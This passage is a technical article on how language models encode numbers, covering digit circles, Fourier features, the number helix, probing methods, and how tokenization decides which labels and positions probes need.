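Levy and Geva also tested the probes, which were trained only on numerals, on numbers written as words, from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy in Llama 3 8B peaked at 68.6% (35 of the 51 words) at layer 14, so the probes can't have relied entirely on how numerals are written. This is a fairly easy test of abstraction, though, because a word such as "forty-seven" names its two digits separately. Words like "twelve", which don't, would be a better test. The peak accuracy may also be slightly inflated, because it is the best result from many layers on a small set of words.

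### Why a digit code might resist noise

Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number digit by digit, even in a model that has a single token for 378, protects against noise. If a model stores 120 as a position on a number line, an error of 1% moves it to about 121, and the answer is wrong. If it stores the digits 1, 2 and 0 separately, an error of 1% in each is too small to change any of them. Later layers could then round each digit back to its correct value, so that small errors don't build up.

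To represent 378, a number line has to be accurate to about 0.13%, while each decimal circle can be off by up to 5% of a full turn. The effect of a larger error depends on the digit. An error of one step in the hundreds digit turns 378 into 278 or 478. A digit code would therefore make fewer but larger errors, which fits the errors in multiples of 10 and 100 among the model's wrong sums.

This argument gives a reason a digit code would be useful, but Levy and Geva did not measure the noise in either kind of code. The argument also applies more to storing a number than to calculating with it. If models estimate carries on a continuous scale, as Wen and colleagues propose, addition is still sensitive to small errors wherever a column is close to carrying.

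### Other codes in the same hidden state

Levy and Geva tested only natural numbers, so it is unknown whether the circles extend to fractions. They also probed numbers that stood alone in the prompt, whereas in the pens problem the model would have to compute 378 itself.

The results also don't show that digit circles are the only exact code. A feature that turns continuously and repeats every 100 numbers would also carry information about the tens digit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model used even to work out what month is six months after August. Interventions on these features had to be scaled by a factor of 10 to change the answer, which again suggests that they are not the only information the model uses.

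Multiplication errors also hint at a second code, for whether a digit is odd or even. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 multiplications. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and correct digits were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. For 27 × 14, which is 378, such an error would be far more likely to give 358 or 398 than 368 or 388. A slip to a neighbouring digit on a circle of ten digits would instead change odd to even or even to odd. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself, but they examined only the answers, not the hidden states. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, although those last two got so few answers right that they may have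 been guessing.

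## Periodic features and the number helix

A periodic feature is a component of the hidden state that repeats each time the number grows by a fixed period T. A feature with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, which could explain why Qwen3.5-2B often got a digit of a product wrong but still got its parity right. Bolton and colleagues also found that the same model's wrong products were on average only 1.1% off, so it may represent rough size separately from the exact digits.

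Researchers look for periods with the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves. Suppose a model has one vector v(n) for each number n from 0 to N − 1. Any single coordinate of these vectors, listed in order of n, is a sequence of N values. The transform multiplies this sequence by a wave and adds up the products. If the coordinate rises and falls in step with the wave, the total is large, and otherwise the products mostly cancel. Fu and colleagues write the transform for all coordinates at once, in slightly different notation, as

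F(k) = (1/√N) Σₙ v(n) · exp(−2πi·kn/N)

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine wave that complete k cycles over the N numbers, so their period is T = N/k. If N is 1,000, k = 100 corresponds to a period of 10 and k = 500 to a period of 2. The power at a period is ‖F(k)‖², and a spike is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

Spikes at different periods can come from the same feature. Any pattern that repeats every 10 numbers is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. If a model used an unrelated vector for each of the ten last digits, its spectrum would have power at all five periods.

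### Fourier features in addition

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL to add two numbers of up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right. The vectors for its number tokens had spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

The same periods appeared in the model's scores for possible answers. Each attention and MLP output raises or lowers the score of every number from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers with the same residue as 108 modulo 5 and 10. Other outputs gave higher scores to all numbers close to 108. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to pick out 108.

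Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needed these waves by filtering them out of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after the filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods longer than 10.4 | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Periods of 10.4 or less | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, its errors were all smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention mainly determines its residues. The division isn't strict, because removing the short waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

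The periodic features came from pretraining on text. A GPT-2 XL trained on addition from random weights had no spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from random weights but 100% when the researchers gave it fixed number vectors from the pretrained model. The pretrained vectors clearly help, although they differ from random ones in more than their periodic features.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, also adds along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses the final digits 6 and 9 to get a final 5, and together they give 95. In 2025, researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98, which is about the right size and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so this account is incomplete. The model also has features for sums that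 begin with 9, which is not a periodic pattern.

### The helix formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined rough size and periodic features in one formula. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the hidden states after the first layer had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Their position along the main direction of variation changed almost linearly with the number up to 99, with a sharp break at 100, which is one reason the researchers stopped at 99.

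The spectrum was sensitive to how many numbers went into it. With the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, it had a spike at period 2, but adding one more number made the spike disappear. The spectrum of an odd number of values has no component with a period of exactly 2, but that alone should shrink the spike's height by only about a third.

The formula models the hidden state for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

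B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine terms, one for the line and two for each of the four periods. C is a matrix whose nine columns are the directions of these terms in the hidden state. With a single period, the points would form an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle as it climbs. The number helix has four circles that share one line. The circle for period 2 is only two points, because its sine is zero at every whole number.

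Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They used only numbers below 100, which cover a single cycle, so the fit could not show whether the pattern repeats. Feucht and colleagues later found a period-100 feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which makes repetition more plausible.

To fit the helix, the researchers recorded the hidden states at the token for a and used principal component analysis to reduce them to 100 dimensions. They used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicted these 100 values from B(a). Finally, they reversed the reduction to get C, which predicts the full hidden state from B(a).

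### Replacing hidden states with the fit

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone would not show that it does. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, such as 52 + 14 instead of 27 + 14. At the first number's token, they replaced the hidden state with the helix fit's approximation of the state for 27 and measured how much the score of the right answer, 41, increased. They compared this with inserting the real hidden state for 27 and three other approximations of it: the first nine PCA components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with powers of the number up to the ninth.

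The table gives the effect of each approximation on GPT-J in six tasks, as a percentage of the effect of the real hidden state. Each effect is measured at its best layer. A value above 100% means the approximation raised the score more than the real state did. Integer division drops the remainder, so 27 divided by 5 is 5.

| Task | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
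| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5 (integer division) | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real hidden state and clearly beat PCA, even though PCA's nine directions capture as much variation as possible. The result held when the researchers fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect.

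The helix did worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the hidden states may contain further structure that the model uses for these tasks. For multiplication, the helix achieved only 66% of the full effect and hardly improved on the polynomial. The pens problem starts with 27 × 14, and the model may use features for this step that a probe based on the helix would miss.

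Removing the line made little difference in any task. This is weak evidence about larger numbers, because the period-100 circle alone gives each number below 100 its own position.

### Adding by rotation

A model can add two numbers on a circle by starting at the angle for a and rotating by the angle for b. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models do this on all the circles of the helix, a method they call the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into scores for the possible answers. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

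The rotation might rely on the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

but the researchers could not isolate this calculation in the model. The identity matters for probes because it multiplies features of a by features of b, and a linear probe can only add them. If a and b vary independently and every residue is equally common, a regression probe that receives only copies of a and b can do no better than guess the centre of the circle for a + b. A position on that circle is therefore better evidence that the model did the addition than a reading of the sum's size, which a linear probe can assemble from copies.

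Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether a straight line is enough for addition. They fitted one to GPT-J's hidden states for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. This gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Over that range, an R² of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact addition.

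### Predicting the vector and reading the number

The helix formula predicts the hidden state from the number, while a probe does the reverse. A formula can do well at one task and badly at the other. A feature responsible for 0.1% of the variation in the hidden state hardly improves the helix's fit, yet a probe could read it perfectly if nothing else varied along its direction. The helix could account for most of the variation but still give poor estimates of the number if the rest of the variation lay along the same directions.

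Kantamneni and Tegmark plotted the circles by applying the pseudo-inverse of C, written C⁺, which recovers the terms of B(a) from any vector that lies exactly on the helix. A real hidden state also has a remainder r that the helix leaves out:

h = C · B(a) + r

C⁺h = B(a) + C⁺r

The reading is therefore off by C⁺r. At the last token of the pens problem, r could include traces of 27, 14 and 59. A probe trained directly to predict B(a) can learn to cancel the predictable part of this error, so with enough training data it should read the number more accurately.

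A linear probe is more likely to overfit than the helix. The helix can't match an arbitrary order of numbers because it predicts thousands of coordinates from only nine terms, whereas a linear probe has thousands of inputs and can.

### How the features combine to give 378

The four periods and a rough estimate of the number's size together identify 378, though no single period does. Each step in the table needs only moderate precision.

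| Feature | Reading for 378 | Numbers still possible | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | Even | 0, 2, 4, 6, ... | Less than a quarter turn |
| Period 5 | Residue 3 | 8, 18, 28, 38, ... | 36° |
| Period 100 | About 281° | 78, 178, 278, 378, ... | 18° |
| Size | About 378 | 378 | 50 |

Periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, so a period-10 feature is redundant, though useful as a backup. Once the last digit is known, the period-100 angle only has to distinguish 78 from its nearest candidates, 68 and 88. Without the other periods, the angle would have to be accurate to within 1.8°.

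Once the residue modulo 100 is known to be 78, the candidates are 100 apart, so any size estimate within 50 of the true value identifies the right one. For 378, that allows an error of up to 13%. The size probe that Yuchi and colleagues fitted to Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3% on simple questions, well within that limit. On numbers from scientific papers, its median error was 19%, so it would pick the wrong candidate more than half the time. For numbers above about 2,200, even a 2.3% error exceeds 50, so an exact reading requires a longer period, such as 1,000, or a more precise size estimate.

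The same features can also produce answers that are off by exactly 10. Suppose a model scores each candidate m for the true value n by adding four waves of equal strength:

score(m) = Σ cos(2π(m − n)/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

| Candidate | 378 | 379 | 380 | 383 | 388 | 478 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.00 | 1.12 | 1.49 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 4.00 |

Among nearby numbers, 368 and 388 are the easiest to confuse with 378, and 478 can't be told apart from it without information about size. GPT-J makes much the same kind of error. When it gave a wrong number for a two-digit sum, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether missed carries caused the low answers, but low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Both periodic features and separate decimal digits predict errors in multiples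 of 10, so these errors, which Levy and Geva took as a sign of separate digits, don't distinguish between the two codes.

### A test for the tens digit

A period-100 wave is easy to mistake for a circle of tens digits. The numbers from 370 to 379 all sit at 252° on a tens-digit circle, whereas on a period-100 wave the angle increases by 3.6° with each number, from 252° for 370 to 284.4° for 379.

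A spectrum barely distinguishes a tens-digit circle from a period-100 wave, since a perfect tens-digit circle would have about 97% of its power at period 100. Averaging the hidden states over all numbers with the same tens digit doesn't distinguish them either. Levy and Geva did this in layer 5 of Llama 3 8B and found that the ten averages formed a circle, but the averages from a period-100 wave would also form one.

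The errors of a circular probe are more revealing. Suppose the hidden state contains only the wave, and a researcher trains the probe on tens digits. The best fit rotates the wave back by 16.2°, the average angle it gains within a group of ten. For a number with tens digit d and units digit u, the probe then reads

angle = 36° · d + 3.6° · (u − 4.5)

The probe's output is correct as long as the angle is within 18° of 36° · d. Without noise it is always correct, because the offset is never more than 16.2°. The margin is only 1.8° for numbers ending in 0 or 9, compared with 16.2° for those ending in 4 or 5. Noise should therefore cause the most tens-digit errors in numbers ending in 0 or 9. On a true tens-digit circle, every number has the full 18° margin. If the noise in the angle is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10°, the expected error rates are as follows.

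| Units digit | 0 or 9 | 1 or 8 | 2 or 7 | 3 or 6 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period-100 wave | 43% | 30% | 19% | 11% | 8% |
| Tens-digit circle | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The direction of the errors is also evidence. If the probe relies on the wave, it should mostly misread the 7 in 370 as a 6 and the 7 in 379 as an 8. Extra errors only on numbers ending in 0 would be weak evidence, because round numbers appear in different contexts from other numbers and their hidden states might be noisier. Adding a units-digit feature to the hidden state would not remove the pattern, because correcting the angle requires multiplying that feature by the wave, which a linear probe cannot do.

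If the probe makes too few errors for this comparison, the researcher can plot its unrounded angles against the units digit. The slope should be 3.6° per unit for a wave and zero for a tens-digit circle. An intermediate slope would suggest that the hidden state contains both.

### A spike without a readable residue

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the last digit. They sort the numbers into T classes by residue modulo T, so for T = 10 the class containing 378 also contains 8, 18 and 28. They add up the power at period T and at its shorter harmonics, such as 5 and 2.5 for T = 10, and call the total Φ. Dividing Φ by N gives the spread of the class averages around the overall average.

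The first of the theorem's two parts is that if Φ is zero, no linear probe can classify the residues better than chance. The proof shows that all the class averages are equal, which isn't enough for this conclusion. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the one-coordinate vectors −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so Φ for period 2 is zero, yet a probe that labels negative values even and positive values odd classifies four of the six correctly. The claim does hold for probes fitted by ridge or logistic regression, because when the class averages are equal, these probes fit their training data best by giving the vector zero weight.

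The other part says that however large Φ is, the residues may still be almost unreadable for a linear probe. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with vectors that have a single coordinate:

v(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

Here ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T, rounded down. Take T = 10, A = 5 and the numbers from 0 to 999. If B is 0.03, all numbers ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43 and those ending in 9 between 45 and 48, so a linear probe can separate them. If B is 50, then v(n) is 5n, so 378 is at 1,890, 379 at 1,895 and 388 at 1,940. The last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear probe with ten labels can divide a line into at most ten intervals, so it gets the last digit right for at most 10.9% of the numbers, although Φ is the same in both cases. A regression probe could still recover the number exactly by dividing by 5.

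What matters is how far apart the classes are compared with the within-class scatter, meaning the differences among the vectors for 8, 18, 28 and so on. Fu and colleagues measure this with Fisher's ratio:

separation = max over directions u of (uᵀ S_B u) / (uᵀ S_W u)

S_B describes the spread of the class averages, and S_W describes the scatter within classes. The spectrum gives the total spread of the averages but doesn't show whether that spread lies along directions of small or large scatter.

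### Similar spectra, different probe results

Fu and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Besides a transformer, they included Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, and an LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997. All of them had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers trained linear probes to read residues from the number vectors and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect accuracy:

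κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

| Network | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 | Accuracy at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 | 87% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 | 80% |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 | About 10% |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 | 45% |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher ratio was about a hundred times smaller. The LSTM's within-class scatter was far greater in some directions than in others, and it obscured the periodic signal. Adding residual connections, the same additive updates that transformers use, made the scatter more even and the residues partly readable.

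Spikes can arise from the frequency of numbers alone. When Fu and colleagues represented each number only by how often it occurs in the training text, the spectrum had the same spikes, presumably because people favour round numbers. When they trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, drawn with the original frequencies, the spikes remained but the probes fell to chance. When they instead moved real sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, κ at T = 10 dropped from 85 to 29. How well probes can read a number's residues therefore depends largely on the words and other numbers around it.

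Linear probes read residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in eight widely used pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-2 XL, κ at T = 10 was 99.4, so this result gives no reason to doubt Zhou and colleagues' conclusions about that model. Their filters also changed the model's answers, which is stronger evidence than a spectrum.

### Choosing periods for a probe

A spectrum can suggest periods to try, but only a probe's accuracy on held-out numbers shows whether the residues are readable. A researcher who tests only the periods with the tallest spikes may also miss others. DeepSeek-V3 has the same spikes at 2, 5 and 10 as the other models, which give little reason to test 7 or 9, yet Fu and colleagues' probes read its residues modulo 7 with a κ of 84 and modulo 9 with a κ of 92. A sinusoidal probe uses waves of many periods at once, so the researcher doesn't have to choose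 which period to test. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that models consistently converge on wave-like number vectors.

A spectrum is even less reliable for a latent intermediate value. Each number token has only one vector before the first layer, but a product such as 378 can come from 27 × 14, 18 × 21 or 42 × 9, each with a different hidden state. To compute a spectrum, a researcher would probably average these hidden states for each product. This removes variation between problems that affects a probe, so the spectrum could show a clear spike even if the probe fails on individual problems.

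A probe may also read a wave that has no effect on the model's answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined how several recent models represent counts. At the last position tested, probes could read waves of period 10 in every model. The readings were better than waves calculated from a linear estimate of the count in only two models, so in the others the probe may have detected only size. The researchers then rotated the period-10 component by the angle corresponding to one to nine extra counts. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the number that matched the rotation.

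## How tokenization decides what to read and where

Computing a spectrum of number vectors requires one vector for each number. Many models have number tokens only for the ten digits, so 378 becomes three tokens, each with its own vector. Models with longer number tokens also split numbers from 1,000 upwards. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines which digits each token contains, and therefore which labels a probe needs and where it should read.

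### Digits, chunks and irregular pieces

Early tokenizers had no special rule for numbers. They used byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. This splits numbers irregularly, so 710 might have its own token while 711 does not. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists how language models of the time split numbers into tokens. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B used one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into chunks of three digits, starting from the left. Claude 2.1 and the first OLMo model still used plain byte pair encoding.

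Some of these entries are now out of date. Llama switched to chunks with Llama 3, and OLMo did with OLMo 2. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows a tokenizer of this kind splitting 2718281 into 271, 828 and 1. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight models also have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. Sasaki and colleagues report that Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits and that Olmo 3 mainly uses groups of three.

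A few developers group digits from the right instead. The tokenizer of Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and Strouse's results as the reason.

| Scheme | Example models | 378 | 12378 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen3 | 3, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
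| Chunks of three from the left | GPT-4, Llama 3, OLMo 2 | 378 | 123, 78 |
| Chunks of three from the right | Trinity Large | 378 | 12, 378 |

Researchers may have to infer how a closed model splits numbers into tokens. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used token counts from Anthropic's API to infer that recent Claude models group digits in threes. The token count for a plain number doesn't show whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, because 12378 takes two tokens whether it is split as 123|78 or 12|378.

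Papers often don't say how their models split numbers into tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned the tokenization scheme for numbers, and 83 compared models with different schemes without pointing out the difference.

Even models that give each digit its own token can differ in where a number starts. Cacioli counted three tokens for 100 in Gemma and Qwen but four in Mistral, which gives the leading space its own token. A script that reads a number's first token would get a digit from Gemma and a space from Mistral. Counting back from the number's last token avoids this problem.

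### What to label in 12378

In a model that chunks digits from the left, the place value of the token 123 varies. It stands for 123 tens in 1237, 123 hundreds in 12378 and 123 thousands in 123784. Chunks from the right always count units, thousands, millions and so on.

| Number | Chunks from the left | Worth of the first chunk | Chunks from the right | Worth of the first chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
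| 1237 | 123, 7 | 123 × 10 | 1, 237 | 1 × 1,000 |
| 12378 | 123, 78 | 123 × 100 | 12, 378 | 12 × 1,000 |
| 123784 | 123, 784 | 123 × 1,000 | 123, 784 | 123 × 1,000 |

In general, chunk j of a number with L digits has the place value

from the left: 10^max(0, L − 3j)

from the right: 1,000^m, where m is the number of chunks after it

At the token 123, a model that processes text from left to right has no access to later digits, so it can't determine which of the three numbers it is processing unless the context indicates the length. A probe at that token can reasonably predict the chunk's own value, 123, but not its contribution of 12,300. Chunking from the right has the same problem, because 12 could begin 12,378 or 12,378,000. In *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026), Chetverina proposes adding the place value to the token itself, so that 12378 would become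 12k and 378, but has not yet tested the idea.

Labels for single digits need the same care. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last digit of the first chunk in Llama 3 and labels that digit "hundreds". The label is right for 12378, but the 3 is the tens digit in 1237 and the thousands digit in 123784. The researcher could instead label digits by their position within the token, or probe at the end of the number and label them by place value.

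At the last token, labels for the whole number are the same in every tokenization scheme. For 12378, the base-2 logarithm is 13.60, the hundreds digit is 3 and the residue modulo 1,000 is 378. The schemes differ in how much of this can be determined from the last token alone.

| | One token per digit | Chunks from the left | Chunks from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the last token | 8 | 78 | 378 |
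| Value of the token before it | 7 | 123 | 12 |
| Token that contains the hundreds digit | 3 | 123 | 378 |

In Trinity Large, the last token is 378, so a probe that reads the residue 378 there may only be identifying the token. In Llama 3, the last token is 78, so the same reading shows that the model has moved information about the 3 there from the previous token. In Mistral 7B, the last token is 8, so the reading shows that the model has moved information about both the 3 and the 7 there from earlier tokens. Equal probe scores for the three models would therefore be evidence of different things.

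Leading zeros give some values more than one token. GPT-4's tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, 1,110 in all. The last chunk of 12378 is 78 and the last chunk of 123078 is 078, which are different tokens with the same value. A probe for value needs 1,000 labels and has to give both tokens the same one, while a probe for token identity needs all 1,110.

### Misaligned chunks and a wrong fourth digit

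Singh and Strouse found that the direction in which a tokenizer groups digits could have a large effect on arithmetic. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Writing the numbers with commas forced the tokenizer to group the digits from the right, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the familiarity of commas was probably not the main reason. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help.

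Most of the damage occurred when the sum had more digits than either input, as in this example:

8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536

When 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 is tokenized from the left, the inputs become 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer becomes 118, 315, 36. The first token of each input is in units of ten thousand, but the first token of the answer is in units of a hundred thousand, so no token of the answer is the sum of the two input tokens in the same position. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of such problems right. In nearly all the others, it got the first three digits right and then got the fourth wrong, which is the first digit of the second token.

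The models are old, and Singh and Strouse saw the gap shrink in larger ones. The result is still a reason for probing studies to report accuracy separately for each number length. A probe trained mostly on six-digit numbers, which split into the same chunks from either direction, could fail on seven-digit numbers because the chunk boundaries move.

### Reading a whole number from its last token

In the models discussed here, attention brings information only from earlier positions. Mistral 7B has a separate token for each digit, so when it processes 12378, the hidden state at the 3 can depend on 1, 2 and 3 but not on 7 or 8. The last token is the first position where the whole number can be present, so most experiments read there. Levy and Geva recovered all the digits of most numbers up to 2,000 from the hidden state at the last token in Mistral 7B.

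Fu and colleagues extended the test to numbers up to 999,999, reading residues from the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe reached a Cohen's kappa of 99 out of 100 for the residue modulo 10 and 92 for the residue modulo 1,000. They describe this as a harder test because the last token alone doesn't determine the number, but it often does determine the residue. If they drew the numbers evenly from the whole range, 90% had six digits, and Llama 3's last token for a six-digit number contains its last three digits, which are the residue modulo 1,000. Their finding that the results extend to residues modulo 10,000 is better evidence that information moves between tokens, because for a six-digit number those residues require a digit from the previous token.

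*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tests directly whether a probe can recover every earlier token of a number from the hidden state at its last token. The researchers inserted numbers of two to six tokens, from a thousand up to 10¹⁸, into news articles published after the models' training data ended. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, a sinusoidal probe, which is a classifier whose label vectors follow sine waves, identified the immediately preceding token with 99% accuracy. For 12378, that would mean reading 123 at the token 78.

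Probe accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth chunk back. The model may not copy distant chunks to the last token, since attention can still retrieve them from their original positions. It may also copy them in a form the probe can't read. Either way, reading a long number at several of its tokens is safer than relying on the last one.

The same experiment compared the sinusoidal probe with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for reading hidden states. For each layer, TunedLens learns a linear map plus a constant that converts the hidden state into a form the model's output layer can use, training it to match the full model's final scores for possible next tokens. TunedLens could not recover number tokens more than two positions back, and within that range its accuracy was only about 50%. It found traces of ordinary words up to five positions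 back. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the model retains words better than numbers.

The sinusoidal probe shows that TunedLens missed most of the information about nearby chunks. The sine waves may not be the reason, because the two tools also had different training targets: TunedLens learned to predict the model's next token, while the sinusoidal probe learned to read numbers. A plain logistic regression trained to read the previous chunk would help separate the effect of the sine waves from that of the training target.

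When the number is written in the prompt, the choice of layer seems to matter less than the choice of token. In the same Llama model, sinusoidal probes trained on one middle layer also worked well on most other layers, but not on the first and last. A calculated value is different because it can't be present in layers before the model has calculated it.

### Positions for a value with no token

In the pens problem ("27 boxes hold 14 pens each; 59 pens are removed; how many remain?"), the product 378 has no token of its own, so there is no obvious place to read it. The order of the prompt narrows the options. The table shows what a model could have calculated at each position, leaving aside guesses and memorised problems.

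| Read position | Inputs available | 378 possible? | 319 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | No | No |
| 14 | 27, 14 | Yes | No |
| "each" | 27, 14 | Yes | No |
| 59 | 27, 14, 59 | Yes | Yes |
| Question mark | 27, 14, 59 | Yes | Yes |

If the tokenizer uses one token per digit, 14 and 59 are two tokens each, and "14" and "59" in the table refer to the tokens for their last digits, 4 and 9. The product can't be present at the 1 of 14 because the model hasn't processed the 4 yet.

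At the positions between 14 and 59, the model can't have calculated 319 yet, so a probe can't obtain 378 by adding 59 to the answer. However, a failed probe there is only weak evidence that the model doesn't calculate 378, because the model may not multiply until it reaches the question. Putting the question at the start of the prompt might make it multiply earlier. In the symbolic version, "27 × 14 − 59 =", the last prompt token is the equals sign instead of the question mark.

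Some evidence favours reading from the last token. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied models that answered arithmetic questions without writing any working. They prevented tokens from doing input-specific calculations in the early layers, let information pass between positions in only a few middle layers, and restricted all remaining calculation to the last token. The models still answered a wide variety of arithmetic tasks accurately.

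Late calculation at the last token is thus enough for these tasks. The experiment doesn't show everything the model normally does, so an unrestricted model might also calculate a product at 14. The last prompt token is a sensible first choice for a probe, but a negative result there doesn't rule out the other positions.

### Answers written one digit at a time

The tokenizer also affects how much of an answer the model must have computed by the last prompt token. Llama 3 writes 319 as one token, so it needs all three digits by then. Mistral 7B writes 3, 1 and 9 as separate tokens, so it needs only the 3.

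Baeumel and colleagues tested whether this difference appears in hidden states. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch to add three-digit numbers, and independently varied how the inputs and answers were split into tokens. For instance, some models read each number as one token and wrote the answer digit by digit, while others did the reverse. All numbers were written backwards, so 578 became 875. This order lets a model work out each digit of a sum without looking ahead, because carries come only from digits it has already written.

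In the models that wrote digit by digit, linear probes at the equals sign could read only the first digit to be written. Accuracy on the other two digits stayed near chance at every layer. In the models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. How the inputs were split made little difference.

When a sum is written in the normal order, its first digit can depend on carries from later digits. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits in the normal order and found that models that wrote one digit at a time represented some later digits before writing them. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the last layer at the equals sign. Chance accuracy is about 0.10.

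| Input | Answer digit | Reversed order | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Second | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Single digits | Third | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | Second | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Whole numbers | Third | 0.18 | 0.56 |

These models have only about 3.4 million parameters and were trained only on addition, so the exact figures won't carry over to large language models, but the logic of the task does. If a probe can't read the 9 in 319 at the question mark in Mistral 7B, the model may not have computed it yet.

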